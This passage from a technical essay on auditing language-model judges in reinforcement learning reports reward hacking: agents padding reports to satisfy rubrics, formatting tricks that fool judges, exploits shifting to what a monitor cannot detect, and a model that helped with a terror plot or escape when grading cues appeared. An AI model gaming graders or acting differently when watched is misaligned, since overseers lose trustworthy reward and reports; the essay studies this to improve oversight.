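If there are too many disagreements to read, the trainer can estimate how often the check's rejections are wrong and correct the rate. Let $w$ be the share of rejected rollouts that actually succeeded. The apparent rate is the judge's pass rate on the rejected rollouts, so the earlier equation for the pass rate applies, with $w$ as the success rate. Solved for the judge's true false positive rate, it gives

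$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{apparent FPR} - w(1-\text{FNR})}{1-w}$$

In the example, $w$ is 60 out of 460, or 13%, and the formula turns the apparent 25% back into 14.5%. In practice, $w$ has to be estimated from a sample. If a person reads 100 randomly chosen rejections and finds 13 correct rollouts, the 95% interval for $w$ is 8% to 21%, and the corrected false positive rate could be anywhere from 6% to 19%, before counting the uncertainty in the apparent rate. The formula also assumes that the judge recognizes correct work as reliably when the check has rejected it as when the check has accepted it. This may not hold if, for example, an answer's odd format confuses both the check and the judge.

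An estimate of $w$ soon becomes too low, because $w$ rises as the agent improves. The trainer should therefore keep sampling throughout the run, as Cai and colleagues do when they recheck rejected answers.

### Hidden tests and repairs

Agents should not see the tests that grade them. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) classified 893 runs of a coding agent by the first test the agent ran successfully on its own work. In 52% of them, the agent had run the file or module that holds the hidden tests, and 28% of the patches from those runs still failed the hidden tests. A trainer who relied on the tests the agent had run would have wrongly accepted these failing patches.

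Hiding the tests doesn't fix a weak test suite, because an agent can learn from the rewards alone which shortcuts work. Trainers can check for this by keeping some tests out of the reward and using them only for measurement. If success on the rewarded tests keeps rising while success on the others stalls or falls, the agent may be learning to satisfy the check without doing the task. The exact measure in the Countdown-Code experiments served the same purpose.

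Trainers can also repair weak test suites. Rajan ran each new test on the reference patch and, if the patch failed, discarded the test and asked the model to try again. This fixed nine of the 11 weak tasks, compared with three when bad tests were discarded without a retry. Gupta and Joshi put the cost at $3.60. However, a language-model judge decided whether each surviving test would block the wrong patch, which may be less reliable than running the test.

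A test that accepts the reference patch may still reject other correct patches. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* describes a stricter procedure that needs other correct patches to confirm that a new test isn't too narrow. The procedure left 81 tasks unrepaired even though their tests were known to accept wrong patches, most often because every passing patch other than the reference was wrong. Proving that a patch is wrong can also be difficult. Two families of language models both labelled 172 passing patches incorrect, but the study left them undetermined because it had no counterexample that ran.

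For state checks, Shi and colleagues recommend corrupting the key values and confirming that the score drops. They also recommend making the most important facts strict conditions, so that a wrong headline number fails the whole deliverable. Repairing the checks for only some tasks can still help. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, fixing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the reward that had gone to wrong programs.

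Repairing the check in the middle of a run changes the measured error rate even if the judge stays the same. If the trainer has kept the earlier rollouts and their final states, the trainer can regrade them with the repaired check so that the error rates before and after the repair are comparable.

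## Whether the error rate carries over to tasks that cannot be checked

An audit might show that the judge passes 20% of failed maths solutions and code repairs. The trainer would like to conclude that it also passes about 20% of failed research reports. That conclusion depends on carry-over, the assumption that the judge errs on judged tasks at the rate measured on checked tasks. The argument for carry-over has four premises:

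- The judge uses the same skill to grade both kinds of task.
- The agent's outputs on both kinds of task are alike in the features that cause the judge's errors.
- The agent is under the same pressure to exploit the judge on both.
- The check and the judge's rubric aim at the same thing.

Each premise is plausible, and each can fail while the others hold.

### Whether the judge uses the same skill

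Some of a judge's weaknesses affect many kinds of task. If it loses track of long documents, it will do so when reading a report as well as the log of a code repair. But following a proof, predicting what a program will do and knowing whether a source supports a claim are partly different abilities, and a judge may be good at only some of them.

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters. They took hard questions with checkable answers, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. This gave 350 pairs in four categories. A judge saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the right answer, earning no credit if its choice changed with the order.

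| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 54% | 75% | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49% | 43% | 64% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 83% | 80% | 93% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 68% | 90% | 88% | 100% |

Every task in this benchmark can be checked, yet each judge's accuracy varies by 24 to 38 points between categories. GPT-4o and Gemini were most accurate on maths, and the other two judges on coding. An audit of maths alone would have greatly overestimated Gemini's ability to judge code. The coding category has only 42 pairs, so one pair changes a score by 2.4 points. These models are also old now, and in *JudgeProfile* (2026) recent judges score between 71% and 94% on the whole benchmark.

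A trainer can't infer a judge model's error rate on uncheckable tasks from how well the model solves each kind of task. Tan and colleagues found that, overall, a model judges about as well as it solves problems, but this doesn't hold within categories. GPT-4o solved 74% of the coding problems and judged 60% of the pairs correctly, while in maths it solved 59% and judged 75% correctly.

A defender of carry-over can reply that these judges worked without reference answers, and that comparing an answer with a reference is a simpler skill that should vary less between tasks. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) provide some support in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*. They gave two judges, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, an expert's reference answer for each question and measured the judges' agreement using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was above 0.86 on school maths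 and above 0.88 on college questions from at least 48 subjects. Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so this doesn't establish their accuracy.

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with a program's and found that some judges were much less accurate on some kinds of task than on others, even with reference answers. Qwen2.5-7B judged 95.9% of maths answers correctly, but only 58.7% of answers to general reasoning questions, such as those testing common sense. For the Phi-4 and Qwen3 families, the gap was only about 10 percentage points. Letting Qwen3-4B reason before its verdict raised its accuracy on one common-sense test from 71% to 95%, but on maths, a one-word verdict was more accurate for 8 of 13 judges. A trainer who chose a judge's settings by its error rate on maths could easily choose worse settings for other tasks.

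Most reports have no reference answer, and a judge without one may become much more lenient. *QUEST* (2026) describes an agent that writes research reports. A judge scored a reference report alongside the agent's report, which was meant to keep the judge's standards steady. In a preliminary test without the reference, about half of the responses scored close to 1, the top of the scale.

Stronger judges seem to vary less between subjects. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI tested this in medicine and science. In Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, judges marked rubric criteria for answers to 1,000 prompts in each field. The reference was the majority vote of a panel of three leading models from different companies. The table shows the criteria that a judge credited and the panel rejected, as a share of all criteria:

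| Judge | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 31.0% |

For the two strongest judges, the figure for one field is a good estimate of the figure for the other, but for GPT-4o-mini it is off by a factor of two. These figures are not false positive rates, which are calculated only over the criteria the panel rejected. If the panel had rejected half of the criteria in both fields, GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate would have been about 21% in medicine and 40% in science.

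### Whether the outputs are alike

The same agent writes the code repairs and the reports, so its habits are likely to appear in both. If it has learned to end every answer by confidently claiming to have verified the result, and that claim sways the judge, the audit will probably detect the effect. However, the tasks also differ in ways that affect the judge's errors regardless of the agent's habits.

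The error rate may not carry over if the checked tasks differ in difficulty from those that cannot be checked. In the study by Zhou and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, the verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If the checked tasks in a run are mostly easy, the audit will show almost no false negatives, while the judge may be rejecting half of the agent's good work on hard tasks that cannot be checked.

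Ambiguity has a similar effect. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges classified items by accuracy and were right on about 94% to 99% of the items marked "nearly agree" but on only 60% to 70% of the ambiguous ones. With the basic prompt, the judges were right on 96.6% of all items, and the ambiguous items, about 8% of the total, accounted for 359 of the 406 errors. If half of the items had been ambiguous and accuracy on each subset had stayed the same, overall accuracy would have been about 81%. Checked tasks need an answer that a program can recognize, so a judge will probably grade most of the ambiguous tasks.

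Choosing checked tasks that match the unchecked ones in length, difficulty and ambiguity can help, but the trainer also has to avoid tuning the judge on the tasks used to measure its errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code repositories from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 repositories, its rating exactly matched the reference on 80% of them. The same prompt matched on 51.9% of the full set of 54, which included the original 15. If the judge still matched on 12 of those 15, it matched on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

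All 54 were the same kind of task, so the drop comes mainly from overfitting rather than a change of subject. Some of it may come from the reference ratings, because senior engineers rated the 15 repositories, but a language model calibrated on their ratings rated the other 39. This is also one engineer's field report, not a controlled study. Still, a trainer who rewrites the judge's prompt until it does well on the checked tasks should expect a similar drop.

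Outputs can also change in quality. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained judges on pairs of maths answers by weaker models and tested them on answers by stronger ones. All nine combinations of judge model and training method lost accuracy, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Every judge also did somewhat worse on new questions than on questions it had trained on. These losses are smaller than the gaps between subjects, and an audit measures them if it keeps using the agent's latest outputs. Problems arise when the agent improves faster on one kind of task, because the judge then grades strong outputs there and weak ones elsewhere.

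### Whether the agent is under the same pressure

The agent has the same incentive to fool the judge on checked and unchecked tasks only if the judge's grade is the reward on both. Wahi describes an optimization loop in which a model repeatedly rewrote the prompt of a contract-reviewing agent to raise its scores. A judge graded the agent's written reasons. The rewrites filled those reasons with vocabulary that the judge favoured, and the share that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at identifying defective clauses. A program can compare the clauses the agent flagged with human decisions, but an audit limited to that comparison would have found nothing unusual. This loop changed a prompt rather than a model's weights, but reinforcement learning creates the same incentive.

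Mahmoud and colleagues show how much a judge's errors on judged tasks can grow during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on rubric grades from one judge and tested it every 25 steps. At each test, they calculated the share of the judge's newly credited criteria since the previous test that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

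The rise was 26 points in medicine and 12 in science, although GPT-4o-mini had made fewer errors in medicine before training. Measuring errors only before training would therefore have wrongly suggested that science was the greater concern. Agents with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the agent trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

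One part of this study supports carry-over. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause:

| Cause | Share of wrong credits |
|---|---|
| The answer met only part of a criterion with several parts | 36.0% |
| The judge credited something that the answer left unstated | 34.6% |
| The judge accepted a related idea or topic in place of the exact one | 29.4% |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were almost the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. The agent produced more errors of the same kinds, so a trainer could hope to see them on checked tasks as well, if those tasks allow the judge to make them. The precise-instruction tasks in the *Olmo 3* recipe would be a better place to look for the most common of these errors than maths problems with one numerical answer, because they have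 criteria with several parts, each tested separately by a program.

The agent may also learn to behave differently on checked tasks, which the next section takes up.

For judged tasks, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs neither a check nor a stronger judge. They put the rubric in the agent's prompt, have it write ten answers, and compute how much less likely the agent would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the agent improves, because it learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point at which the panel's grades peaked. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training rewards kept rising to the end and gave no such signal. The method shows when improvement stops but doesn't measure the judge's error rate, and so far the evidence comes from one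 study with one training run per setting.

### Whether the check and the rubric aim at the same thing

A check for a code repair tests whether the bug is gone, but a rubric for a report can leave out much of what makes the report good, so a judge can apply the rubric correctly and still reward bad reports.

Mahmoud and colleagues found this even with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They asked the three panel models to compare the trained agent's medical answers with those of the untrained model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained agent on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained agent's answers had changed as follows:

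| Quality, rated without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics likely explain this. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The agent learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong.

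Comparing the judge with a better judge that uses the same rubric won't reveal this problem, since both will grade the answer as meeting the criteria. Double-graded maths problems won't reveal it either. The judge could have a measured false positive rate of zero on checked tasks while nearly every update makes the reports worse.

The panel's ratings without the rubric may be wrong. The three models may be biased against long answers, while some doctors might prefer a complete one. Mahmoud and colleagues used no human graders for this comparison and say that the panel may share weaknesses with the judges it assesses. But the panel also rated the answers as less factually correct, which is not a matter of taste, and all three models agreed on the direction of the change. HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by physicians, showed the same pattern.

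How closely a check, a rubric and people's preferences agree depends on the field. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) estimates, for 28 tasks, how much of what people prefer can be put into words and how much a program could check. The two shares tend to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.63 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.85). Part of this correlation comes from the method, because the share a program can check can't exceed the share that words can express. Code, maths and law have the most room for rewards based on checks. In peer review, neither written criteria nor checks capture much of what a model trained directly on the preferences can detect. If research reports are more like peer review than like code, the premise that the error rate carries over is weakest on exactly the tasks the trainer is worried about.

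### The exact condition

Carry-over in its simple form requires the judge's overall error rate to be the same on checked and judged tasks. A weaker condition is enough. The trainer sorts tasks into strata, groups that share a task type, a length and a level of difficulty, and assumes two things:

1. Within each stratum, the judge's error rate is the same for checked and judged tasks.
2. Every stratum that contains judged tasks also contains some checked tasks.

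The trainer can then measure the error rate in each stratum and combine the rates in the proportions found among judged tasks. If $f_k$ is the false positive rate in stratum $k$ and $w_k$ is that stratum's share of the failed rollouts on judged tasks, the false positive rate on judged tasks is

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{judged}} = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

The false negative rate works the same way, with shares of successful rollouts.

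Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove a general version of this for judges that state a probability that an answer is correct. If answers of the same kind are equally likely to be correct in both domains, and the first domain includes every kind of answer found in the second, then reweighting the first domain's answers to match the mix in the second gives the judge's exact error there. They also prove that without some such assumption, no method that uses labels from only one domain can guarantee an accurate judge in the other, because two situations can look identical to the trainer and differ only in which answers are correct. For instance, a batch of heat-pump reports might quote prices from a supplier's catalogue that neither the trainer nor the judge can open. The reports and the judge's scores would be the same whether or not the prices were right,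 so any method would give the same result in both cases and be wrong in at least one.

The second part of the condition is easy to verify by counting. The first part can't be verified on judged tasks, but the trainer can test something similar. They can treat one type of checked task as if it had no check, predict the judge's error rate on it from the other types, and compare the prediction with the check's results. If the audit can't predict the error rate on code from the error rates on maths and instruction-following, it probably can't predict the rate on reports either. A successful prediction is weaker evidence that the method works on reports, because all the tasks in the test are checkable and reports are not.

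Narrower strata make the first part more plausible but leave fewer checked tasks in each. Three task types, three lengths and four levels of difficulty give 36 strata, so 205 failed rollouts would average fewer than six per stratum. Difficulty is also hard to measure on judged tasks, because the usual measure is the agent's success rate, which the trainer can estimate on those tasks only from the judge's verdicts.

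### Reweighting the measured rate

Suppose that the checked tasks include short answers and some long analyses that end in a known figure, which serve as the counterpart of reports. The judge's false positive rate is 5% on short answers and 25% on the long texts:

| Stratum | False positive rate | Share of failures, checked tasks | Share of failures, judged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 5% | 80% | 10% |
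| Reports | 25% | 20% | 90% |
| Overall rate | | 9% | 23% |

The audit's pooled error rate is $0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 25\% = 9\%$. With the proportions found among judged tasks, it is $0.1 \times 5\% + 0.9 \times 25\% = 23\%$. The judge's error rate on each kind of task is the same in both calculations, but the judged tasks include more of the kind with the 25% error rate.

The weights are shares of failed rollouts, and on judged tasks the trainer doesn't know which rollouts failed. But the trainer can count the rollouts in each stratum and estimate its success rate by correcting the judge's pass rate. With 100 short answers and 900 reports, and estimated success rates of 80% and 40%, 20 short answers and 540 reports would have failed. Reports would then make up 96% of the failures, and the error rate would be 24.3%. The difference is small here, but it grows when the agent is much better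 at one kind of task.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because most of the weight falls on a small part of the audit. If 41 of 205 double-graded failures are on long texts and the judge passed 10 of those 41, the 95% Wilson interval for its pass rate on long-text failures is 14% to 39%, and long texts carry nine tenths of the weight. The trainer can improve the estimate by auditing more long texts. With these rates and weights, an audit of 205 double-graded failures would be most precise if about 95% of them were on long texts, instead of 20%.

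The result still depends on the long texts with a known figure being similar to reports without one. A judge may recalculate the figure and notice that it is wrong, but be unable to tell whether a report's recommendations are sound. In that case, both the 25% and the 23% are too low.

### Tasks with no checked counterpart

Some judged tasks may not resemble any checked task. If the agent also writes condolence letters, no stratum of checked tasks will tell the trainer much about the judge's errors on them. Suppose that such tasks account for 30% of the failures on judged tasks and that the 23% rate applies to the other 70%. The judge might catch every failure among the 30% or pass every one of them, so the overall rate could be anywhere between

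$$0.7 \times 23\% + 0.3 \times 0\% = 16\%$$

and

$$0.7 \times 23\% + 0.3 \times 100\% = 46\%$$

More auditing doesn't narrow this range, because small counts don't cause it. If the trainer assumes that the judge passes between 5% and 60% of the failures with no counterpart, the range narrows to 18% to 34%, but that assumption needs its own justification.

Human grading does better. If people grade a random sample of the uncovered tasks and find 50 failed rollouts, of which the judge passed 20, the interval for the judge's error rate on those tasks is 28% to 54%. If the 23% is right, the overall rate is then between 24% and 32%, which removes nearly three quarters of the earlier range.

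### What a wrong rate does to the corrected pass rate

The Rogan-Gladen correction, which Lee and colleagues applied to language-model judges, is only as good as the match between the examples that supply the error rates and the ones being corrected. If the judge passes 70% of reports and its false negative rate is 5%, the corrected rate depends on the false positive rate as follows:

| False positive rate on reports | True success rate |
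|---|---|
| 16% | 68% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 32% | 60% |
| 40% | 55% |
| 46% | 49% |

If the judge's false positive rate is between 16% and 46%, the agent's true success rate could be anywhere from 49% to 68%. The human grades narrow the false positive rate to between 24% and 32%, which puts the true success rate between 60% and 65%.

The table also shows how an agent can get worse during training while its average reward stays the same. If its true success rate on reports falls from 67% to 55% while the judge's false positive rate on them rises from 20% to 40%, the judge passes 70% of reports both before and after. A trainer who still measures a 20% false positive rate on code and maths will keep estimating the success rate on reports at 67%.

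Correcting a pass rate with borrowed error rates can make it less accurate. In Fiedler's maths test, the judge's pass rate for Gemma 3 was 3.8 points too high. Correcting it with the judge's error rates on Qwen 2.5's answers left it 7 points too low. Both models had answered questions from the same subject, so a trainer has less reason to trust error rates measured on code when correcting pass rates for reports.

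### Direct tests of carry-over

Laddha and colleagues directly tested whether judges' accuracy on checkable tasks predicts their performance on open-ended ones, using 16 judges of up to 14 billion parameters. Judges that were more accurate on eight checkable benchmarks also tended to agree more with people's ratings of summaries (correlation 0.84) and with two much larger models' ratings of conversations (correlation 0.61).

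The first result supports carry-over, since a judge that does well on checkable tasks also tends to rate summaries well. The second is weaker evidence because it rests on only 16 judges and 80 conversations, and the 95% interval around 0.61 runs from about 0.16 to 0.85. Phi-4, the most accurate judge on the checkable tasks, came ninth on conversations. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, came fifth on the checkable tasks and first on conversations. A trainer who relied on the audit to choose between these two would have picked Phi-4, the worse judge of conversations.

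For recent and larger judges, the relationship may be weaker still. Seven of the judges in *JudgeProfile* scored between 71% and 94% on JudgeBench, which has checkable answers, and between 59% and 66% on Arena-Expert, which uses people's preferences. The correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.02, and Kimi K3 scored highest of the seven on JudgeBench and lowest on Arena-Expert. The paper's second score for each judge and benchmark doesn't show a positive relationship either. But people often disagree about which answer is better, so the Arena-Expert scores may be low and close together because the votes are noisy rather than because the judges are poor.

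These tests also show which judge is better, not what a given judge's error rate will be. Judges could keep the same ranking on both kinds of task while each made four times as many errors on open-ended ones. JudgeBench, *SLMJury* and the Scale AI study provide fairly strong evidence that error rates differ between kinds of task, with different judges and different ways of measuring error. Evidence that a rate can carry over is limited to the strongest judges and to neighbouring fields such as medicine and science.

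In these comparisons, the judge's error rate on open-ended tasks is hard to measure. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) takes its "gold" labels for these tasks from the majority vote of three stronger language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues use a similar panel. Because stronger models can share the judge's errors, such studies probably overstate how well the error rate carries over.

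*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trained a system to predict which judges would be reliable on a given item. Only some of the patterns the system learned still held in domains it hadn't trained on. Adjusting the judges' scores to match people's ratings sometimes helped and sometimes made the bias worse.

Afrin and Shihab ran the largest test, with 13 judges, eight kinds of task and 1,176 transfers. In each transfer, they fitted an adjustment to a judge's stated probabilities on one kind of task and applied it to another. They first tested whether the difference in how often answers were correct on the two kinds of task predicted the error after transfer. The correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. So even if an agent succeeds equally often on checked and judged tasks, a trainer can't infer much about whether the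 judge's error rate carries over.

Reweighting by the wording of the questions didn't reliably repair the transfers either, although the same code worked on artificial examples built to meet the conditions. This is probably because similar wording doesn't make two questions equally hard to judge. Afrin and Shihab got better results with labels from the new kind of task. An adjustment fitted on only 16 of them did harm in 9% of transfers, compared with 34% for one fitted on the old kind of task. Most of the judges were small, each kind of task had only 40 items, and none of the tests followed an agent through training. All eight kinds of task also had an automatic way to label answers, though a rough one for summaries. For research reports, someone would have to write the 16 labels by hand.

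## When the agent can tell which tasks are checked

An agent can write sound patches and padded reports in the same training run if checked and judged tasks look different and reward different outputs. It doesn't have to know that an audit exists or intend to deceive anyone.

### How ordinary training teaches two habits

If the check sets the reward on patches and the judge sets it on reports, training can make summary tables rarer in patches and more common in reports, as in the earlier example. The two kinds of prompt have little in common, so the agent can learn both habits at once.

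*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned the simpler behavior of running to the right rather than seeking the coin. Similarly, an agent that writes tables in reports may have learned only that reports begin with tables.

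The difference between the prompts can be slight. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) trains SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, in six toy environments. In each one, the agent can't exploit the reward on half of the prompts, and it can learn to recognise that half by a superficial feature. For example, a correct answer to a question about an object earns 1.0, but the agent also earns 0.1 for each word such as "indeed" or "quite" if the question is about colour.

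The environments also have a monitor that detects only some exploits. When the trainers penalized or discarded the outputs the monitor caught, the agent kept exploiting the reward, almost entirely in ways the monitor couldn't detect. A check that sets the reward on checked tasks could similarly remove the exploits the audit can detect and leave the rest.

The audit might reveal little. Suppose agents A and B both train on patches and reports. As before, the judge passes 80% of failed outputs that have a summary table and 5% of failed outputs that don't. It also fails 5% of successful outputs. Both agents put summary tables in 5% of their failed patches. Agent A also puts them in 5% of its failed reports, but agent B puts them in 60%.

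| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate in the audit (patches) | 8.75% | 8.75% |
| Reports that the judge passes | 69% | 69% |
| Estimated success rate on reports, corrected with the audit's rates | 70% | 70% |
| True false positive rate on reports | 8.75% | 50% |
| True success rate on reports | 70% | 42.5% |

The trainer can calculate only the first three rows, which are the same for each agent. Double-grading more patches would make the 8.75% estimate more precise but wouldn't help the trainer distinguish the agents. To do that, the trainer would have to examine the reports or change the tasks.

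### Misbehaviour where grading is apparent

Many automatically graded tasks are malformed or impossible, so they can teach a model to cheat. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic tested how training on flawed checks affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. They collected dozens of examples of the resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, hacking and gaming benchmarks.

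On tasks that had nothing to do with hacking, benchmarks or grading, Hacker Opus behaved no worse than the regular model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet when someone tried to persuade it to. But the researchers could get it to do these things by adding a prompt that said it would be graded and placing a clearly visible grader in its environment.

The experiment is good evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on signs of grading. It is weaker evidence about an audit, which compares tasks graded by a program with tasks graded by a judge. The blog's account includes no such comparison and no rates of misbehaviour. Anthropic also chose the environments for their flaws, so a normal training mixture would probably have a milder effect.

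An agent could also have the opposite effect from agent B. A maths problem that asks for a single number looks more like a test than a request for a report does. If an agent tried harder to fool the judge on tasks that looked like tests, the audit would overstate the judge's error rate on reports.

Habits sometimes spread from one kind of task to others. The same blog post describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. This did not happen when the model was trained to write insecure code for a cybersecurity class, so a habit may spread less when the training gives an innocent reason for it.

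*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) reports a run that trained Qwen3-4B on questions from the HotpotQA dataset, with GPT-4o as the judge. At around step 400, the agent's judged accuracy on another dataset, SimpleQA, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. The agent had found a formatting style, with headers, bullets and bold text, that the judge passed, and it carried this style over to SimpleQA. An audit on SimpleQA would have caught the problem even though training used HotpotQA. However, both datasets consist of factual questions, so they are much more alike than patches and reports are. The jump did not appear in three other models or in runs with other mixtures of rewards.

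As Astral Codex Ten explains, the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist suspects that reflexes, such as a clickbait writing style, carry over from graded tasks to ungraded ones, but that plans a model works out over many steps do not. If the same applies between checked and judged tasks, an audit has a fair chance of catching a reflex such as adding summary tables to patches. It would probably miss a plan such as planting a misleading source early in a research task and citing it in the report.

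John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, instead distinguishes between types of grader. As the blog interprets him, he thinks that models can hack automated graders but can only flatter or game graders that use rubrics. If he is right, an audit would be less useful, because the agent might learn to flatter the judge only on judged tasks, leaving little flattery to measure on the checked ones. Neither conjecture comes from a controlled experiment, and Nostalgebraist's rests on his everyday use of two models.

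### Crowd workers who recognize gold questions

Companies that mix gold questions into paid labelling work have a similar problem with their workers. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, found that cooperating workers can identify the gold questions because the company has only a limited number of them. Randomizing the questions or generating them with a program doesn't prevent this.

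In an experiment with data from a popular crowdsourcing platform, Checco and colleagues found that workers who knew which questions were gold (checked against known answers) spent more time on them. They didn't neglect the other questions, so the overall quality of the work rose. But if the extra time makes the answers to gold questions more accurate, a company that uses those questions to measure accuracy will overestimate the accuracy of the other answers.

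An agent can likewise improve at patches without getting worse at reports, and the trainer would be wrong to assume that the reports had improved too. Unlike gold questions, which measure the workers who recognize them, checked tasks measure the judge, while the agent is the one that behaves differently. Recognizing a checked task gives the judge no advantage unless the trainer updates it on the results, as the Kimi K2 developers do.

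### Testing for a difference

Without running the agent, a trainer can find out whether checked and judged prompts differ. They take equal numbers of each, train a classifier on most of them to predict which are which, and test it on the rest. If the two kinds look alike, the classifier will be right about half the time.

A classifier that tries to tell checked tasks from judged ones will be right nearly every time on a mixture of maths problems and chat requests, as the trainer would expect. The test is more informative on tasks of one type, such as long analyses, some with a known numerical answer and some without. The classifier might then rely on a phrase such as "give the final figure on its own line". The trainer can remove the phrase from the checked tasks, or add it to the judged ones, and repeat the test.

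The agent may be able to tell the tasks apart even if a classifier gets only 50% accuracy, because the agent is usually a much larger model and also sees the tools and files that come with a task. If the classifier succeeds, a cue exists, but the agent's behaviour may not depend on it.

The classifier can also sort the audit's results. In this invented example, the trainer groups 205 failed rollouts on checked tasks by how much each prompt resembles a judged one:

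| Classifier's probability that the task is judged | Failed rollouts | Judge passes | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 150 | 9 | 6% |
| 10% to 50% | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| Above 50% | 15 | 5 | 33% |

The pooled rate is 10%, but the rate is 33% on the checked tasks that look most like judged ones, so the rate on judged tasks is probably closer to 33% than to 10%. The last group has only 15 failures, so its 95% Wilson interval is wide, from 15% to 58%, but even its lower end is above the first group's upper end of 11%.

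The difference could come from task difficulty rather than from the agent's habits. The trainer can rule this out with matched pairs, which are two versions of the same checked task, one with the telltale format and one without. For example, one version asks for the annual cost of a heat pump as a single number, and the other asks for a memo to a landlord that includes the cost. A program can extract the figure from the memo, so both versions can be checked against the same right answer. The trainer runs the agent on both and compares how often the judge passes failed attempts. The trainer should keep these rollouts out of the update, because rewarding the memos with the check would change the habit being measured.

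The comparison needs many failures. If the judge passes 10% of the failures in one version and 20% in the other, the margin of error on the difference is about ±10 points with 100 independent failures per version and about ±6 points with 300.

The judge could also cause the gap by reading memos less carefully than single numbers. To separate the two causes, the trainer can use versions of a task that differ by only one sentence, such as "A program will check your answer", and have the judge grade each output both with and without that sentence in the task. The agent is writing differently if the error rate depends on the version the agent saw, and the judge is grading differently if it depends on the version the judge saw.

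Trainers can add the same sentence to judged tasks. If the agent writes fewer summary tables in reports when the prompt mentions a grading program, its use of tables depends on the apparent grader. The trainer can count tables automatically without otherwise checking the reports, but has to suspect a particular feature first. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by instilling contrasting beliefs in a model. Trainers could adapt this by leading one copy of the agent to believe that programs grade reports and another to believe that language models do.

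### Building checked tasks that resemble judged ones

A trainer can try to remove the difference instead of measuring it. Website tasks are a promising place to start, because a live site rarely lets a program inspect its database. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* used a coding agent to build working copies of 149 sites, each with its own database, and language models to write 7,400 tasks with checks. A copy took about 84 minutes to build and cost $3.60 on average. On a copied site, the agent being trained searches, filters and fills in forms as it would on the original, and a program can verify the result.

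Training on the copies also helped on websites the agents hadn't seen. On the WebArena benchmark, success rose from 7.9% to 13.9% for Qwen3-4B and by 9 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. This transfer doesn't show that an agent exploits a judge equally on copies and on other websites.

In a small evaluation by four graduate students, search on the copies worked in 81% of cases, so an agent could recognize a copy by its broken search box. The raters also found that the checks decided correctly in only 76% of cases. The most common cause of errors was a database reset that filled the site with different random data, which the developers say they can detect and fix by rerunning the validation programs. Until that is fixed, a trainer who used these checks in an audit would count many of the checks' errors as the judge's.

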